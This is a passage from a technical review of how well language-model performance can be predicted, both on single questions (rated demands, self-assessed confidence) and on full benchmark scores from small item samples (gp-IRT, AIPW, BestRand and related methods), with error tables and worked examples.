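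Even these figures overstate typical performance, because Shang, Tang and He report the 90th percentile of each set of AUCs instead of the average or the median. Suppose 60 models answer each question, half of them correctly, and a worthless predictor ranks the models at random. Its question-wise AUC will average 0.5 but vary by chance, and the 90th percentile will be about 0.60. If only six of the 60 models solve each question, the AUC varies more and the 90th percentile is about 0.66. Reporting the 90th percentile raises every method's figure, so the comparisons between methods are more trustworthy than the levels. The failure across scenarios is also worse than it looks, because if the 90th percentile is close to 0.5, the AUC for the typical model must be at least as low, and is probably lower.

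Shang, Tang and He draw a suitably modest conclusion, that such predictions can supplement direct testing on representative questions but not replace it.

### Rating what a question demands

An embedding mainly records a question's topic, and a topic that predicts difficulty in one dataset may not predict it in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates what each question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it requires, since ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.

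Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, with levels defined by written rubrics that include examples. A story that tests whether the reader understands another person's false belief might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 could answer a question at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and five of the researchers checked a sample of 900 ratings. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and the researchers' consensus was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good, according to the 2026 version in *Nature*.

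The ratings help explain why results differ so much between benchmarks that are all supposed to test mathematical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. A typical GSM8K question rates 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning, while typical questions in the hard part of OlymMATH rate around 4 and sometimes 5.

To predict single answers, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a separate random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, for each of 15 language models. Each forest used the 19 numbers for each question and only its own model's results. One model's answers aren't enough to determine how hard each question is, so that information comes from the ratings, while the model's thousands of answers show how much each demand affects it. The forest learns what each level means for the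 model from that model's successes and failures, so the method doesn't assume that a question hard for people is equally hard for the model.

They compared the forest with two predictors that work directly from the text. One used simple word embeddings, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they trained for the purpose. The table shows AUCs averaged over the 15 models, giving more weight to more accurate models.

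| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's overall average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Rated demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama model, but they required much less training time. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, each forest took about four seconds to train on a laptop, while the Llama predictor took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The ratings became the better predictor as the questions became less familiar. The word embeddings had no predictive value on held-out benchmarks. For GPT-4o their AUC was 0.40, worse than guessing, apparently because words associated with success in the old benchmarks were associated with failure in the new ones.

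The AUC of 0.50 for the average makes the results on familiar tasks look more impressive than they are, because it is based on a single average over the whole collection. A tester with results from familiar tasks would also know the average for each benchmark. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on one about calculating dates. If the tester predicted GPT-4o's benchmark average for every question, and the 20 benchmarks were equally large, the AUC would be about 0.81, compared with 0.88 for the rated demands. Most of the apparent advantage over the single average on familiar tasks therefore comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. The AUC also combines questions from many benchmarks, so it does not show how well the ratings order questions within one benchmark.

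The tests on unfamiliar questions are more informative. The training data may still include tasks similar to a held-out one, since the 63 tasks come from only 20 benchmarks. Holding out a whole benchmark leaves no average for it, so an AUC of 0.75 is evidence that the ratings carry over to another kind of question.

Performance was harder to predict for o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, than for the weaker GPT-4o. The AUC for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions for the strongest models and to gaps in the combinations of demands that the 63 tasks cover. They expect a broader collection of tasks to bring results on new benchmarks up to those on familiar tasks, but this remains to be tested.

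Their filtering may have made all the predictions look better. They began with 21,996 questions and removed those that GPT-4o judged to have wrong answer keys, subjective answers or ambiguous wording. They then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models grading GPT-4o's answers did not clearly agree on whether they were correct. This filtering is reasonable for a study of ability, but users also ask ambiguous questions. It may also help explain why all three predictors did best on GPT-4o when the tasks were familiar, since the last filter removed doubtful results for that model in particular.

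On its web page about the ADeLe project, Microsoft claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on new tasks. The figure seems to come from those two models' AUCs on familiar tasks, which are 0.882 and 0.870. An AUC isn't the share of correct predictions, and the AUCs fall to 0.826 and 0.818 on held-out benchmarks.

The ratings have a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how closely predicted chances match actual results. The researchers sorted the forecasts into ten bands and compared the average forecast in each band with the share of right answers. On held-out tasks, the typical gap was 2.2 percentage points for the rated demands and 7.5 for the trained Llama model. A forum post on the work, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, describes the gain in AUC over the Llama model as marginal and emphasizes the gain in calibration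 more. Good calibration helps someone decide whether to trust a model with a task, but it isn't enough. On familiar tasks the plain average is also well calibrated, since it predicts 71% for a collection of which GPT-4o gets 71% right.

### Asking the models themselves

A tester with no earlier results can ask a model to predict whether it will succeed. In *RPRA* (2026), language models predicted the score that another model, acting as judge, would give their answers. Without examples or past results, their predictions varied widely in accuracy from one dataset to another. Models that reason at length were often better at predicting, while the smaller models typically did no better than random guessing, and sometimes worse. To address this variation, *RPRA* gave each model a report card with its most common score on each dataset, which is similar to a plain average for each benchmark.

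Even when a model's confidence helps predict whether it will answer correctly, it may reveal more about the question than about the model. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compares several ways of predicting whether a particular model will answer correctly, on six benchmarks with one representative model for each. One method asked the model 20 times whether it would succeed and counted how often it answered yes. Another pooled a single yes-or-no judgement from every model in the study. The pooled judgement had the higher AUC in every case but one, which was nearly a tie. If a model's confidence reflected its particular strengths and gaps, its own 20 judgements should have had an advantage. The result suggests that confidence mostly reflects how hard a question seems in general, and that many models together estimate this better than one does alone.

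Pooled confidence could therefore serve as a rough measure of difficulty for a question that no model has answered, even before anyone has written an answer key. Another option is a separate classifier that reads only the text of the question, which matched or beat the model's own confidence on three of the six benchmarks, covering law, mathematics and general knowledge. On two others, about scientific programming and olympiad mathematics, a classifier beat the model's own confidence only when it could also read the attempted answer. A classifier that needs the attempted answer can help check it, but can't predict before the attempt whether the model will be correct.

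## Experiments that predict the scores of new and stronger models

Running a full benchmark can be expensive. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) report in *tinyBenchmarks* that evaluating one model on HELM takes over 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or costs over $10,000 in fees. Developers would therefore like to estimate a new model's full score from 50 or 100 items. Earlier models have already answered every item, so the items are calibrated and only the model is new. The simplest method is to draw items at random and report the share the model gets right. Other methods also use the earlier models' answers.

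The plain average is better suited to predicting a model's score than to predicting single answers, because the score is itself an average. If a model would score 60% on the whole benchmark, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of 4.9 points and is typically off by about 3.9. Halving that error takes four times as many items. To improve on the plain average, a competing method must reach the same precision with fewer items.

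### A hundred chosen items

Maia Polo and colleagues' method, known as gp-IRT, has five steps.

1. Fit a 2PL with several abilities to the earlier models' answers.
2. Sort the items into 100 groups with similar fitted properties, and pick the most typical item from each group. Its weight is the group's share of the benchmark.
3. Test the new model on these 100 items and take the weighted average of its results. This is the first estimate of its full score.
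4. Estimate the model's abilities from the same answers, then calculate its chance of success on every item it hasn't taken. Averaging these chances together with its actual results gives a second estimate.
5. Combine the two as λ × first + (1 − λ) × second.

The weight λ depends on how far each estimate is likely to be off:

λ = B² / (B² + V).

B is the typical error of the IRT estimate, measured on earlier models left out of the fit, and V is the variance of the weighted average. If B is 2 points and the weighted average of 100 items has a standard error of 2.5 points, λ is 0.39, so the IRT estimate gets most of the weight. With 400 items, the standard error halves and λ rises to 0.72, so the correction matters most when the tester has few answers.

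On MMLU, which has about 14,000 items, 100 chosen items gave an average error of about 2 points. Random sampling, spread evenly over the subjects, needed more than 400 items to match this. This agrees with the ordinary formula, which gives an average error of about 2 points for 400 random items when the score is 60%. The advantage over random sampling was smaller on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, where 200 random items were enough.

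These comparisons split the models at random, so the tested models resembled those used for calibration. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested the method on the most recent models and found similar errors, even when they held out three months of newer models. But newer models on a public leaderboard are not necessarily much stronger than older ones. The researchers warned that a rapid rise in capabilities could cause errors, and recommended updating the items and their properties with data from newer models.

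### From weaker models to stronger ones

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested for that danger in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one test, the methods learned from a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the lower-scoring half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

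| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Ridge regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| IRT estimate alone (step 4) | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the tested models resembled the earlier ones, the earlier models' answers helped a lot. Ridge regression on random items did better than gp-IRT on carefully chosen ones, so most of the benefit came from learning how the sampled items relate to the full score. The plain average of 100 random items was off by 3.3 points, the same error as gp-IRT with 50 items but a larger one than the regression with 50. These average results don't quite support Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's claim that a random sample twice as large beats every other method.

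With stronger models, the regression's error more than quadrupled. Raising the number of items from 50 to 200 barely reduced it, so an unlucky sample was not the main cause. The IRT methods were much less affected, but on average they too did worse than random sampling. With 50 items, only AIPW, explained below, still had a lower average error than random sampling, and its error was lower on 18 of the 19 benchmarks.

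Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same reversal with a better regression. Their method picks items that are highly informative about the total score but overlap little with one another, then predicts the total from the results on those items and on pairs of them. They used 30 earlier models and a tenth of the items from each of seven benchmarks.

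| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models | Pairs in wrong order, similar models | Pairs in wrong order, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected items with regression | 1.5 | 10.5 | 8% | 24% |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 10% | 13% |
| Average of a random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 | 12% | 12% |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 12% | 12% |

Here too, the earlier models came from the lower-scoring half and the stronger ones from the top 30%. On the stronger models, only AIPW did better than the plain average of a random sample, and its lead was within the margin of error. The regression's ranking of the models went from the best of the four to by far the worst.

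Learning from the bottom half of models and testing on the top 30% is a harsh test, because it leaves out the models in between. A developer with a new leading model can usually learn from the previous leaders. But when Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao learned from the bottom 70%, the regression's error fell only to 7.6 points. Unfamiliar developers were much less of a problem, since the error stayed at 1.5 points when the researchers left out a whole family of models, such as Qwen, and predicted its scores.

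Their main interest is in models similar to earlier ones, such as successive versions of a model during training. The regression is the better tool for these models, and the plain average discards useful information. For a model expected to set a new record, the evidence favours random sampling, with or without the AIPW correction.

### Why weaker models mislead

In a hypothetical benchmark of Rasch items, half have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4. The earlier models have abilities between −1 and 1, so they solve between 27% and 73% of the easier items but at most 5% of the harder ones. Among these models, the full score is almost exactly 0.54 times the score on the easier items, minus 1 percentage point. A regression fitted to these models will reproduce this relation and give the harder items very little weight, because results on them hardly vary.

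| Model's ability | Easier items | Harder items | Full score | Prediction from the easier items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1% | 14% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 53% |

The relation fits all the weak models but predicts a score 21 points too low for the strong one. Testing the strong model on more items doesn't help, because the error comes from the weights. A rule for selecting items can make the prediction worse. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao's rule, for example, favours items of medium difficulty for the earlier models, and a much stronger model may solve all of them.

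IRT works better because its curves allow success rates on harder items to start rising at higher abilities than those on easier items. With correct difficulties, it would predict 74% for a model of ability 4. But the weak models provide little evidence about those difficulties. If 30 models have abilities spread evenly between −1 and 1, about half of the harder items will have no successes, and their estimated difficulties will depend on the prior.

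Estimating the full score from a random sample's average requires none of this information. Each item is equally likely to be selected, so the sample's expected average is the full score, 74%, even if the new model is very different from the earlier ones. Equal weights are correct here because the full score counts every item equally. This is separate from the argument that equal weights lose little precision when measuring ability. It also doesn't make the 74% a guide to scores on other benchmarks, because a model's true score depends on the items.

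### Using predictions to correct a random sample

AIPW stands for augmented inverse propensity weighting, a technique from the statistics of missing data. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt adapted it to benchmarks. The tester first gives the new model a random sample of items. A ridge regression then learns to predict the new model's result on an item from the earlier models' results on that item. The tester applies the regression to the whole benchmark and calculates

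estimate = average result on the sample + (average prediction for the whole benchmark − average prediction for the sample).

The part in brackets estimates how much harder or easier the sample is than the whole benchmark. Say the model gets 70% of the sample right, and the average prediction is 68% for the sample and 64% for the benchmark. The sample seems to be 4 points easier than the benchmark, so the estimate is 66%. If every prediction were 20 points too low, the two averages would be 48% and 44%, and the estimate would still be 66%. If the regression predicted the same chance of a correct answer for every item, the bracket would be zero and the estimate would be the model's score on the sample, 70%.

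The ridge regression in the earlier comparison learns from the weak models how results on some items relate to the full score, and its prediction is the estimate. AIPW fits its regression to the new model's own answers and uses it only to adjust for which items were drawn. With AIPW, bad predictions therefore fail to reduce the error, but they do little harm if the sample is reasonably large.

When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, AIPW can reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of up to r², where r is the correlation between the predicted and actual results. At a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall by up to a quarter and the typical error by up to about 13%. With 50 items, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt observed error reductions of 30% for similar models and 13% for stronger ones, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.5. Weak models' answers still help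 predict which items are hard for strong models, but less than they do for similar models.

AIPW's advantage shrinks as the sample grows. With 200 items and stronger models, it reduced the error by only 2%. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than random sampling with 100, but the larger random sample was better for the models least like the earlier ones.

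### Lucky and unlucky samples

A random sample is right on average over many draws, but a tester usually makes only one. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, worked out how the error varies from draw to draw when every model takes the same sample. Part of the error is common to all the models, because an easy sample raises all their scores. The rest differs from model to model. For a sample of k items from a benchmark of N, the standard deviation of the common part is

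√((N − k) / (k(N − 1))) × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M),

where M is the number of models, σ is the standard deviation of one model's results across items, and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results.

For a random sample of 100 items from 1,000, with many models that score about 70% and a correlation of 0.3, the common part of the error has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Adding models doesn't reduce it further, because a bad draw affects all the models that find the same items hard. Random sampling usually does well, but the error averaged over the models, most often about 3 points, exceeds 5 points in at least 4% of draws.

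As in generalizability theory, this shared shift distorts any claim about how much of the benchmark a model solves but mostly cancels out in a ranking.

Ling and colleagues propose BestRand, a method for avoiding unrepresentative random samples. The tester draws a random pool four times as large as the intended sample and runs five inexpensive "probe" models on it. A program then draws 128 random samples from the pool and keeps the one on which the probe models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. Every new model is tested on this sample and scored by the plain average, so the probe results affect which items are used but not how they are weighted.

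On 44 text benchmarks, with samples of 2% to 50% of the items, the average error was 2.9 points for BestRand, 3.5 for a single random sample and 3.7 for the tinyBenchmarks method. When the probe models were weak and the tested models were strong, the errors were 1.7, 2.0 and 2.5 points, respectively. BestRand also had the lowest error when the probe models were older than the tested models.

The comparison with tinyBenchmarks is less informative than it looks, because all the methods learned from only five models, and five answers per item are far too few for IRT. When Ling and colleagues used results from hundreds or thousands of models, the methods that learn from past results improved, and the best of them did about as well as BestRand.

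BestRand reduces the error of plain random sampling from 3.5 to 2.9 points, roughly what 40% more random items would achieve. For a sample of 100 items, BestRand needs 2,000 answers from the probe models, while the larger random sample needs 40 more answers from each new model. If all answers take the same compute, BestRand uses less in total only after about 50 new models. That point comes sooner if the probe models take less compute to run or their answers are already on file.

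### A benchmark without right and wrong answers

The usual IRT models also need results marked right or wrong. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, compared a Rasch model with the plain sample average on four tasks from HELM. Three, on law, medicine and mathematics, have right or wrong answers. The fourth, WMT-14, is a translation task that uses BLEU, a graded score for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference. The table shows the average error in points with 64 items, when the earlier models included none from the tested model's family.

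| Task | Sample average | Rasch model | Average score of the earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 4.8 | 3.9 | 9.3 |
| MedQA | 4.3 | 3.6 | 13.1 |
| MATH | 3.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 |
| WMT-14 translation | 2.0 | 12.8 | 4.9 |

IRT reduced the error by about a fifth on the first three tasks, but on translation its error was six times that of the sample average. Ignoring the new model's answers and predicting the earlier models' average score would have been more accurate there. The Rasch model's error on translation was 13.3 points with 16 items, and more answers hardly reduced it.

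A likely cause is that Maia Polo and colleagues convert graded scores into right and wrong ones, choosing a cut-off so that the share of scores above it equals the average score. This preserves the average over all the earlier models together, but not each model's own average. If most translations score close to the cut-off, a slightly better model will pass it much more often, so a small difference in quality will look large. The plain average avoids this problem because it can use the graded scores as they are.

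Helm and colleagues' own method, the Data Kernel Perspective Space (DKPS), compares the text of the answers. It turns each answer into an embedding, places models with similar answers close together on a map, and predicts a new model's score from its position. With a single LegalBench item, its error was 9.0 points, compared with 46.2 for the sample average and 9.3 for predicting the earlier models' average score without testing the new model. With 64 items, DKPS beat both the sample average and the Rasch model on law and translation, but on mathematics its error was 7.0 points, well above theirs. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) extends the approach to cases where the earlier models answered different items.

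### Accurate totals from inaccurate predictions

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning More from Less*, tested whether methods that estimate the full score well also predict which items the model will get right. They compared gp-IRT with their own method, RepCore, which chooses items using the internal activations of earlier models. Both methods learned from ten earlier models. The table shows results with 20 items on two benchmarks. Agreement is the share of items whose predicted result (right or wrong) matches the actual one.

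| Benchmark | Average error, gp-IRT | Average error, RepCore | Agreement, gp-IRT | Agreement, RepCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6.8 points | 6.9 points | 63% | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | 6.5 points | 6.7 points | 65% | 74% |

The two methods estimated the full score about equally well, but gp-IRT mispredicted considerably more individual items. Zhang, Hu and colleagues give two reasons why a low average error can hide these mistakes. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, and a method can keep its errors small by pulling every prediction towards the overall average.

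Errors on individual items can cancel out completely in the total score. If a model gets 60% of the items right, and a program picks 60% of the items at random and predicts success on those and failure on the rest, its estimate of the full score is perfect. But its predictions are correct on only 52% of the items, compared with 60% if it predicted success on all of them.

Pulling predictions towards the average can also reduce the error without improving the ranking. On BIG-Bench Hard with 20 items, gp-IRT's average error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.7 for the average score on a random sample. But both methods' rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.79 with the true ranking.
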